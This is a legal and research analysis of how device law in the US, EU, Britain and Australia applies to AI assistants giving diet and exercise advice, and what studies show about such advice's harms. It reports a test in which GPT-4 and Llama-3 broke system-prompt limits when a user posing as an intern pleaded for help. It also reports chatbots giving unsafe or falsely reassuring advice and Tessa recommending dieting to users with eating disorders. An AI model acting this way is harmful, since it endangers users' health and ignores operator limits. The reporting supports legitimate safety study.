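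The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. Each model received a prompt describing it as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation. Under the prompt's rules, it could support a health professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, and it could not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency. The researchers first asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model, then repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples copied from FDA guidance.

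| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final text) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

*Share of answers that resembled the output of a regulated device, from Weissman and colleagues.*

The examples did not help in emergencies, and with them Llama-3 broke the rules more often after the intern's plea. In preventive care, Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with an apology. The paper rates all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with its own list, where Llama-3 recommends aspirin for an opioid overdose.

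The preventive-care result is the most relevant to wellness advice, and it is reassuring that both models ended up within the rules when nothing was urgent. The emergency result is less informative. Few people would want a chatbot to withhold the instruction to give naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose, because of a regulatory category, and the researchers note that bystanders already give it.

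The experiment also did not measure intended use. An earlier version, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), called such answers non-compliant. The published paper calls them "device-like" and defines that by what the output is useful for, "independent of whether such use is intended or permitted". The change was correct because device law depends on the company's intent, so a model can produce a diagnosis without anyone having broken that law.

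The percentages are not a reliable guide to current assistants, because both models are old and companies have trained their successors differently. The researchers also told the models to hold back, whereas newer consumer products invite people to share their test results. A written instruction is probably still a weak substitute for a technical limit, so a company that relies on an instruction should test whether it works.

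### Tools for doctors and tools for patients

The rules in that prompt come from another exclusion in the 2016 Act, for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. The exclusion covers software functions that give recommendations to a health-care professional, if the professional can independently review the basis for them and does not have to rely primarily on the software. It also limits the data the software may use. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) reports that the FDA relaxed its reading of the exclusion on 6 January 2026, the same day as the new wellness policy. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the revised guidance still requires that a clinician be able to check the software's reasoning for the exclusion to apply.

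The exclusion does not cover products for patients. According to the 2024 version of the Weissman study, decision support for patients or caregivers is a device whatever its output contains. The legal category is clear, although the FDA does not necessarily enforce the rules against every such product.

The reasoning is that a doctor who reads "consider reducing the insulin dose" can compare it with the patient's history, reject it, and take responsibility for the decision. Most patients cannot make that comparison, and the law does not expect them to. The odd result is that a company whose AI assistant openly offered consumers help with treatment decisions would be in a worse legal position than one that offered the same help to doctors, and in a much worse position than one that offered it to consumers while denying that it was medical. Showing users the sources behind an answer might make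 the answer safer, but it does not solve the problem.

### What FDA leaders have said

Speaking about chatbots in January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told Fox Business that companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, and that the "only stipulation" is about claims that something is medical grade. He added that the FDA did not want people changing their medicines based on an estimate, and that it would still guard against major safety concerns.

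Taken literally, Makary's remarks amount to the claims-only test that the FDA refused to adopt in 2021. They are also hard to reconcile with the letter the agency sent WHOOP six months before he made them. He was speaking on television about priorities, and his remarks do not amend a regulation, but they indicate that the FDA was unlikely to bring the case Martin and Peile wanted while he ran the agency.

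It is uncertain how long that will remain true. By August the FDA had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, and had begun to distance itself from some of Makary's announcements. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency told Representative Diana DeGette that policies Makary had announced in journal articles were not guidance. That exchange did not concern chatbots, but a television interview has no better legal standing than a journal article.

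The FDA's new leaders have said little about when a general-purpose assistant becomes a medical device. In a press release of 18 August, Diamantas spoke of innovation and improving patients' health, and Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, called generative AI devices "poised to reshape the health technology landscape". Both were talking about products that are already devices. The discussion paper announced in the release leaves open which of an assistant's functions count as devices.

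### The fasting plan from different companies

If the person using the fasting plan has no disease, the FDA would have little evidence that the software has a medical purpose. The company claims only to help with weight loss, and the strongest evidence of a medical purpose is that the software read some blood tests.

The diabetes version gives the FDA more evidence of intended use, but perhaps not enough. A user's mention of type 2 diabetes shows what the user wants. To show what the company intends, the FDA would look for advertisements about blood sugar, internal tests of the assistant's diabetes advice, or records showing that the company knew many people with diabetes were using it this way. The regulation also counts written statements by a company's representatives, so the FDA might try a newer argument, that when the assistant writes "this should bring your blood sugar down", the company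 has made that statement. The word "representatives" fits salespeople more easily than software. But the company built the assistant to answer customers' questions, and a court could reasonably treat the answers as the company's statements.

In the insulin version, no employee has read the medication list, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. Makary's worry about people changing their medicines also applies, though the problem here is that the plan makes a change in insulin dose necessary without telling the user.

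Now suppose that other companies issue the same plan, word for word.

| Who offers the plan | Who receives it | Stated purpose | Status in US device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general AI assistant | The user | Wellness, not diagnosis or treatment | Probably not a device in the healthy version; open to dispute in the other two |
| A maker of diabetes software | The patient | Managing type 2 diabetes | A device, probably needing FDA review before sale |
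| A maker of software for clinics | The doctor, who can check the reasoning | Helping doctors treat diabetes | Not a device, if it meets the other conditions of the decision-support exclusion |

The second row now has a real example. In December 2025 the FDA cleared software from UpDoc for managing type 2 diabetes. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared medical software in which patients interact with a large language model, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. Earlier that year, the Weissman study reported that the FDA had authorised no language model for decision support. The same underlying model could fall in either row. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, notes that general models would probably meet the device criteria if companies marketed them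 for clinical decisions.

The user cannot tell from the plan whether it came from a medical device or a wellness product. If someone on insulin follows the diabetes company's plan and ends up in hospital, the company generally has to report to the FDA that its device was linked to a serious injury. If the plan came from an assistant that the FDA treats as a wellness product, device law does not require anyone to report the injury.

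## Medical purpose: the line in European, British and Australian law

In Europe, as in the United States, the legal status of an AI assistant depends on what its maker intends it to do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation, covers software that the maker intends for a specific medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. A company that sells a device in the EU must put a CE mark on it to declare that it meets the regulation's requirements, and for most medical software a notified body must check this first.

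Under Recital 19 of the regulation, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the rules, "software intended for life-style and well-being purposes is not a medical device". The recital also excludes general-purpose software, even if people use it in health care. The maker of an AI assistant that gives wellness advice can invoke both exclusions. The general-purpose exclusion dates from a 2007 amendment to the directive that preceded the regulation, and legislators added the wellness exclusion in 2017. They also added prediction and prognosis to the list of medical purposes, so an app whose maker promises to forecast a user's risk of diabetes is now more clearly a device.

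The regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's enforcement discretion for software that links healthy habits to a disease. Preventing disease is a medical purpose in Europe. If a company advertises that its walking app helps prevent type 2 diabetes, the app is probably a device and the company has to meet the full requirements.

The regulation also limits the evidence authorities can use to determine the maker's purpose. They may use the label, the instructions, promotional or sales material, and the maker's clinical evaluation. The FDA can consider a company's knowledge of how customers use a product, but that is not on the European list.

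### Three rulings from the Court of Justice

The EU's highest court first dealt with the limits of the definition in *Brain Products* (2012). BioSemi sold equipment that records brain activity, and a competitor argued that it needed a CE mark because the definition includes investigating a physiological process. BioSemi answered that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. According to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Court Of Justice Clarifies Meaning Of Medical Device* (2013), the judges sided with BioSemi because otherwise sports equipment that measures organ function would need certification for no public-health reason. The same reasoning keeps a running watch, and by extension software that reads its data, outside the definition.

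The Advocate General, the court's adviser in that case, had suggested one exception. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports that he thought a product whose nature makes it solely medical is a device even if the maker does not describe it as one. That could matter for an app that only checks symptoms, but it is of little use against an assistant that also does non-medical tasks such as writing cover letters.

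The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called *Snitem* after the French trade association that brought the case, held that software used in a medical setting is a medical device only if the purpose its maker defines is "specifically medical". Software that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, and detects contraindications, interactions or excessive doses, has such a purpose. Software that only stores and transmits records, or only displays the contraindications in a drug's own instructions, does not. If a product has several modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark, and the maker must identify where each module begins and ends. This division is hard to apply to an AI assistant, as is the FDA's function-by-function approach, because one model produces all the answers.

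The latest ruling, *Diagramm Halbach* (2 July 2026), concerned blank hospital wristbands. A German fair-competition association sued a distributor for selling them without checking for a CE mark. The manufacturer's brochure cited statistics on medical errors and said that wristbands help staff give the right patient the right drug. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that a product is a device only if the manufacturer's information about its use indicates a medical purpose and the product is objectively capable of a medical function. The wristbands met neither condition because they only identified people.

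The judges also distinguished statements about how to use a product from background information that helps to sell it. The error statistics were background and did not affect the wristbands' status. On that reasoning, OpenAI's figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health probably have little effect on its status in Europe. Microsoft's statement that users can ask Copilot Health what their symptoms might mean is different because it describes a use.

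### How regulators sort software

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) gives the member states' shared interpretation. It is not binding, but manufacturers and authorities work from it.

To count as a medical device under the guidance, software that is not simply part of another device must do more than store, send or retrieve information. It must also act for the benefit of individual patients, which rules out medical atlases and generic treatment pathways. Finally, it must have a medical purpose. An assistant's statement that soluble fibre can lower cholesterol looks like generic information. A walking plan based on one person's blood tests meets the individual-benefit requirement, so its status depends on its purpose.

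The group names fitness apps, alongside invoicing and e-mail, as software without a medical purpose. But its examples of medical devices include software that recommends personalised exercises to relieve pain from a specific muscle or joint disease, an app that helps people manage depression with exercises and videos, and software that tells patients how much insulin to take. Lifestyle advice, such as advice on exercise, can therefore fall on either side of the line, and so can tools for the public.

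The guidance also states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. Risk matters only afterwards, when the maker works out how strictly the rules apply. The FDA's general wellness policy does consider risk, but not the risk of wrong advice.

### Whether a disclaimer keeps a company outside

If the maker's statements determine the purpose, a company might avoid the regulation simply by denying that its product has a medical purpose. In *Emerging shadow health systems*, the legal scholars van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026) argue that makers can stay outside the regulation through disclaimers and product descriptions, so that tools doing much the same thing face different obligations. They also think that OpenAI's decision to leave European users out of the first release of ChatGPT Health suggests it expected regulatory trouble. This is plausible,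 but privacy law could also explain the decision, as could the feature's dependence on American hospital systems for medical records.

By contrast, the Austrian law firm DORDA argues in *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* that a chatbot that analyses symptoms, suggests diagnoses or influences treatment is a medical device however the company markets it, and that a "no medical advice" notice gives no protection. The firm adds that a company can rely on a wellness purpose only if it technically prevents the chatbot from making medical statements, which is difficult with language models.

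Neither side could take *Diagramm Halbach* into account. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik published their paper eight days before the ruling, and DORDA's post still gives August 2026 as the main start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which legislators postponed in July. The ruling goes against DORDA's strongest claim, that function alone can make a product a device, because it requires both a medical purpose from the maker and a medical function. The coordination group's guidance doesn't support the claim either, since it refers to the purpose as the manufacturer describes it.

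Some lawyers nevertheless think the function test will catch evasive companies. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) describes the test as a corrective in both directions, so makers also cannot escape regulation by leaving out any mention of a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke likewise warns that deleting medical language will not take a true device outside the regulation. This does not seem to follow from a test with two required conditions, because a company that never states a medical purpose fails the first. The judges did not have to resolve this, since the wristbands failed both conditions.

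Looking at everything a company publishes can partly reconcile the two positions. If an advertisement invites people to upload blood tests and ask what is wrong, an authority could find a medical purpose there and give little weight to a disclaimer in the terms of use. It would have much less evidence of a medical purpose if the company's material consistently described wellness coaching. So van Kolfschooten and Petročnik are closer to the current law, but they overstate the protection that a disclaimer gives to a company whose advertising contradicts it.

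In *Is my product a medical device*, the law firm Sidley advises companies to examine an AI product feature by feature. Storing or formatting information is usually administrative. Sidley considers a tool more likely to be a device if it identifies a condition, calculates risks, recommends treatment or suggests a dose. An AI assistant with access to medical records can do all of these in one conversation.

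### How the AI Act depends on device law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include risk management, controls on training data, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and robustness. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* sets out how a health product comes under these duties. For an AI assistant, the steps are as follows:

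1. Decide whether the assistant is a medical device. If it is not, device law cannot make it high-risk.
2. If it is a device, find its risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.
3. Check whether a notified body must assess it. This is required from class IIa upwards, while makers of most class I devices certify their own products.
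4. If a notified body must assess it, the assistant is also a high-risk AI system.

An assistant that its maker presents as a wellness product is not treated as a medical device, so it does not count as high-risk under the AI Act on that basis. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, but its health-related entries cover matters such as emergency triage and access to public benefits, not advice to consumers. Declaring a wellness purpose therefore keeps a company out of both the medical-device rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules.

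While the Act was still a draft, Hauglid and Mahler (2023) warned in *Doctor Chatbot* that systems such as therapy chatbots might fall outside the main safety requirements, although they are among the riskier uses of medical AI.

Some duties apply whatever the assistant's purpose. Its provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. Developers of general-purpose models have other duties, but van Kolfschooten and Petročnik point out that none of these require evidence of clinical validity or of safety in real use. An assistant that identifies itself as AI and then recommends a dangerous fast has complied with the transparency rule, and the ban would not apply if the recommendation was careless rather than manipulative.

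An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the separate list and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the transparency rules still applied from 2 August 2026, but existing systems that generate text and other content had until 2 December that year to start marking their output as artificial. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment did not delay the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

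The link between the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation may weaken further. In the July amendment, legislators rejected the single set of rules that device makers had lobbied for. But the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the Medical Devices Regulation would, according to Taylor Wessing, apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If it passes, proving that an assistant is a device would still matter for safety testing but would bring fewer extra duties under the AI Act.

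### Product safety, platforms and liability

Three other EU laws might cover wellness advice whether or not it has a medical purpose. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe and covers risks from digitally connected products. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik find it of limited use for now because nobody has developed safety standards for health chatbots. An authority could still act against a dangerous product, but it would have no agreed measure of how good the advice should be.

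The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health. In June, van Kolfschooten and Petročnik wrote that ChatGPT was outside the Act's strictest obligations. The Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing as very large search engines in 2023, so the Act may be more likely to cover diet advice shown above search results than the same advice from a separate chatbot. Even then, the company has to manage risks across its whole service and is not answerable under the Act for each piece of advice.

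The new Product Liability Directive could do more for an injured user. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets anyone injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. Whether a product is defective depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use it, so a company's stated purpose matters less than in device law. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms.

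Someone hospitalised after following the insulin version of the fasting plan would therefore have a better case under liability law than a regulator would have under device law. They would still have to show that the assistant was defective and caused the injury, although courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company might also argue that the plan was only information, and that the directive covers software but not information. That argument is stronger for an electronic book than for a system that composed the plan from the user's own records, but no court has yet ruled on it.

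### Britain and Australia

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that put the older EU device directive into national law. *Brain Products* and *Snitem* are rulings on that directive and remain relevant in Britain. *Diagramm Halbach* was decided after Brexit and concerns the newer EU regulation, so it does not bind British courts.

In March 2023 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a language model is likely to be a device if a developer adapts it for medical purposes or promotes it for them. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims. Classification therefore depends largely on the company's own conduct, much as in the EU. Under its *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification* (2025), the MHRA also considers whether mental-health software has "sufficient functionality", which resembles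 the second condition in *Diagramm Halbach*. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare and asked it to recommend a new framework in 2026.

Australia's exclusions are more detailed. Since 2021, its rules have excluded several kinds of consumer software, including products that help people improve their general health by tracking things such as movement, sleep or heart rate, provided the maker does not intend them for serious disease. The health-tracking exclusion is closer to the American general wellness policy than to the EU's one-line recital, because it names the measurements and limits how serious the condition can be.

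Maidment, Christensen and colleagues (2026) state in *Developing policy and regulation for the safer use of artificial intelligence technologies* that ChatGPT and Claude do not meet the definition of a medical device used by Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, because their developers did not design them to diagnose or treat mental illness. They add that a chatbot that followed established clinical guidelines could probably score a standard depression questionnaire and advise people to see a doctor without coming under formal regulation. The regulator has recommended a review of whether newer tools, including software that writes up medical consultations, are medical devices. The paper is about mental health, but its description of general-purpose chatbots applies equally to diet and exercise advice.

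### The fasting plan under the EU test

In the version with a healthy user, the company intends to help that user lose weight, so the recital on lifestyle software applies. The plan is outside device law in both the EU and the United States.

In the diabetes version, a European authority, unlike the FDA, could not rely on what the company knows about its users, because Europe's list of evidence is shorter. It would have to find the medical purpose in the company's material, which does not include a user's remark about having diabetes. The authority would also have difficulty treating the assistant's answers as the company's statements, because the regulation refers to promotional and sales statements, and an answer to one customer's question does not fit that description well.

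European law is more lenient than American law if the company mentions no disease, but stricter if it advertises that its fasting plans help people live well with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's general wellness policy can allow that claim. In the EU, the same claim would suggest that the software is meant to treat or alleviate a disease, which would probably make it a device in class IIa or higher. The company would then need a notified body's approval and, from August 2028, would also have to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

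The insulin version is outside device law in both Europe and the United States as long as the company mentions only weight loss, but adding a warning could have different effects in the two systems. A general warning that fasting can be dangerous for people who take insulin should not make the product a device in Europe, because it is similar to displaying the contraindications from a drug's instructions, which *Snitem* left outside the definition. In the United States, the same warning could count as a disqualifying feature if the FDA's list is read broadly.

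A better remedy would be for the assistant to compare every fasting plan with the user's medication list and stop when it finds insulin. That comes close to what made the prescribing software in *Snitem* a medical device, which was using one patient's data to detect a contraindication. The company could reply that the check is only a safety feature of a wellness product and that the product's stated purpose hasn't changed. That is a good answer after *Diagramm Halbach*. Still, checking the list gives the assistant a more medical function, and a company that wants to avoid regulation could take that as a reason not to check.

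## Low risk: what is known about the harm and benefit of the advice

Device law in the United States and Europe largely leaves lifestyle advice alone, which makes sense if bad advice rarely hurts anyone. For most people that is probably true, since a healthy adult who follows a mediocre walking plan loses very little. But pregnant women, people with kidney disease and people on insulin also ask AI assistants about diet and exercise, and bad advice could do them more harm.

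Lifestyle advice can do harm in four ways. It can contain an error, such as an unsafe supplement dose. It can be sound for most people but dangerous for the person who receives it, like the fasting plan for the user on insulin. It can reassure someone whose symptoms need a doctor. And it can encourage a habit that is already hurting the user, for example by setting ever lower calorie targets for someone with an eating disorder. Researchers have studied some of these harms more than others, and much of the best work concerns illness rather than lifestyle.

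### Wrong facts and the bromide case

The best-documented injury is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide on the internet and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once common in over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety, but too much of it causes psychiatric and neurological symptoms. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He hallucinated and tried to escape from the hospital, but recovered after a three-week stay that began under an involuntary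 psychiatric hold.

Retellings of the case tend to include claims the doctors could not confirm. Live Science's *Man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt ended up hospitalized* reports that the chatbot suggested the swap, but the doctors never saw the conversation. The man told them he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought the answer probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. If the man got a similar answer, the information was correct but dangerous because it lacked context.

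The man had no medical history and did not ask about a disease, so the subject of the advice was wellness. His diet was already extremely restrictive and had left him low in vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate, so the salt experiment also extended a harmful habit. He probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In 2025 the company told Live Science that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, but that does not show whether such prompts change what people do.

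An audit in BMJ Open gives a better idea than a single case of how often chatbots get lifestyle facts wrong. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok). Two experts in each subject rated the answers, and they found 30% of the 250 answers "somewhat" problematic and 20% "highly" problematic (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). Nutrition and athletic performance did worst, scoring 4.35 and 3.74 on a standardised scale where higher is worse, compared with −2.12 for cancer and −2.57 for vaccines (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*).

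Chatbots are evidently not more accurate on a subject just because it seems harmless, though a mistake about protein powder usually does less harm than one about chemotherapy. The researchers suggest that chatbots give poor answers in general partly because their training data includes forums and social media, while much published science is behind paywalls.

The overall figure of 50% probably overstates the share of problematic answers that ordinary users would have seen. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they counted an answer as problematic if it might lead someone to an ineffective treatment, even a harmless one. All five companies have also changed their products since. Nan (2026) cautions in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review of the field, that findings on earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones.

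### Good general advice for the wrong person

The most informative study of lifestyle advice from recent models is *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested advice on vegetarian and vegan diets. In May 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, each answered 58 questions. Five raters with clinical nutrition training judged the 290 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. By majority vote, they rated 47 answers (16%) potentially unsafe. DeepSeek had the fewest, with 6, followed by ChatGPT (7), Copilot (8), Gemini (12) and Doubao (14), but the differences in safety between individual chatbots were not statistically significant.

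All 47 unsafe answers came from 14 questions. The raters considered about two-thirds of the five chatbots' answers to those questions unsafe, and none of their answers to the other 44. The 14 questions concerned supplements and minerals, pregnancy, infant feeding, adolescents and older people, kidney and thyroid disease, lasting fatigue, and numbness or similar symptoms after a change of diet. Zhou and colleagues describe many of the unsafe answers as correct general information combined with unsafe ambiguity. For example, Brazil nuts supply selenium, but the amount varies, so a recommendation to eat them does not ensure a safe dose.

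The 16% figure is not an injury rate, because the raters counted any answer that could plausibly mislead someone, and nobody acted on the advice. Each chatbot also answered each question only once. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but the study used the companies' own web interfaces to test products that the public could use seven months ago.

The researchers gave the chatbots no personal details and switched off memory where they could, so the study covers general information, not personalised recommendations. An assistant with access to a user's records might do better because it could notice the user's kidney disease, or worse if it missed the disease but gave the impression that it had checked. Rating the text alone cannot settle this, because a dietitian who saw only a fasting plan would have to give it the same mark whether the user was healthy or on insulin.

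The harm or benefit of the advice depends greatly on whether the assistant asks clarifying questions. *Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* covers advice to women who run marathons for recreation, from five models that were each asked every question ten times. When the question was about supplements, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned relative energy deficiency, a condition in which athletes eat too little for the training they do, in five of ten answers. It asked a clarifying question before answering in two to four of ten attempts, depending on the topic. Two runners who typed the same question could therefore get different advice, with only one warned about undereating.

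Tests of complete meal plans gave similar results. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* reports the shortfall described in its title and cites a comparison in which ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Copilot wrote weight-loss plans of generally acceptable quality that deviated noticeably from the intended calories. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* cites a panel of nutrition experts who compared ChatGPT's diet plans for people with a disease with clinical guidelines. Agreement ranged from 55.5% for sarcopenia (muscle loss) to 73.3% for non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. Patients with several conditions sometimes received contradictory advice.

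These studies suggest that the risk depends more on whether the user has a disease than on whether the maker mentions one.

### False reassurance

An assistant can also harm people by telling them a symptom can wait. The FDA had a similar worry about WHOOP's blood-pressure readings. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes chatbots that called heartburn probably benign without considering the patient's history. This research concerns illness, but it matters for wellness products because users bring their symptoms to the same assistant.

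Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran the 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health chose among four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it chose a less urgent level than the physicians had. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home.

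The widely reported 52% figure is based on only four cases, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses.

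The figure also depends on how the researchers posed the questions. Their prompt required a single-letter answer and did not allow clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the published cases on six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording of the cases and the answer format.

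| Emergency case | Original prompt, answer by letter | Patient's own words, free answer | Patient's own words, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
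| Share judged not urgent enough | 17% | 50% | 21% |

*Responses that sent the patient to the emergency department, from Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Two AI judges classified the free answers; where they disagreed, the table gives both counts.*

In their free-text answers, the models typically told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or a symptom returned. The judges had to reduce that advice to one level of urgency and chose "24 to 48 hours". When a clinician checked a sample of answers, 20 of 23 seemed safe.

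The replication undermines any claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but it does not show that the product is safe. The Australian team could not test it because OpenAI does not offer it in Australia. ChatGPT Health had also answered "24 to 48 hours" in 15 of 16 responses to the asthma case without test results, although the team's clinician did not think that case clearly required the emergency department.

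Another result from the original test may matter more for assistants with access to medical records. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. Given only symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-line banner in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood tests, which had no bearing on the danger, the banner never appeared. Test results did help in cases that needed only monitoring at home, where unnecessary referrals fell from 95% to 34%.

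Newer models may miss fewer emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory illness, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the figures do not directly measure progress. Even an 8% error rate would be serious in a product that people use instead of calling a doctor.

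### What people do with the answers

In all of these triage tests, a researcher typed in a complete description of the case, but real users leave things out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to find out how much these omissions matter.

The Oxford-led team gave participants everyday medical scenarios and asked them to decide what kind of care to seek and which conditions might explain the symptoms. It randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to trusted websites, most often the National Health Service's.

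Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. The control group, who had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. People with a chatbot were no better or worse at choosing the right care than people without one, and only 43% of answers across all groups were right.

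In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only a third of those suggestions were correct, and users often could not pick the right one. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

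Companies have replaced these 2024 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but doubt that higher scores will necessarily help real users. A model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it, which is a problem for regulating models by their benchmark scores.

The study was about illness, but people can easily leave out important facts when they ask for lifestyle advice too. Someone who wants to lose weight may not think to mention that they take insulin, since it doesn't seem relevant. Connected records could supply the missing fact. This is the best safety argument for connecting them, but it holds only if the software uses the information.

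### Feeding a harmful habit

Tessa, a chatbot withdrawn in 2023, is a clear example of how advice could strengthen a dangerous habit. Researchers had designed it to help prevent eating disorders, and the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, was directing people to it and other resources as it closed its helpline. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), AI features added later caused Tessa to give weight-loss advice. Patient Safety Learning's *Eating disorder group pulls chatbot sharing diet advice* reports that users posted screenshots in which Tessa kept recommending dieting and calorie restriction after they had told it about an eating disorder.

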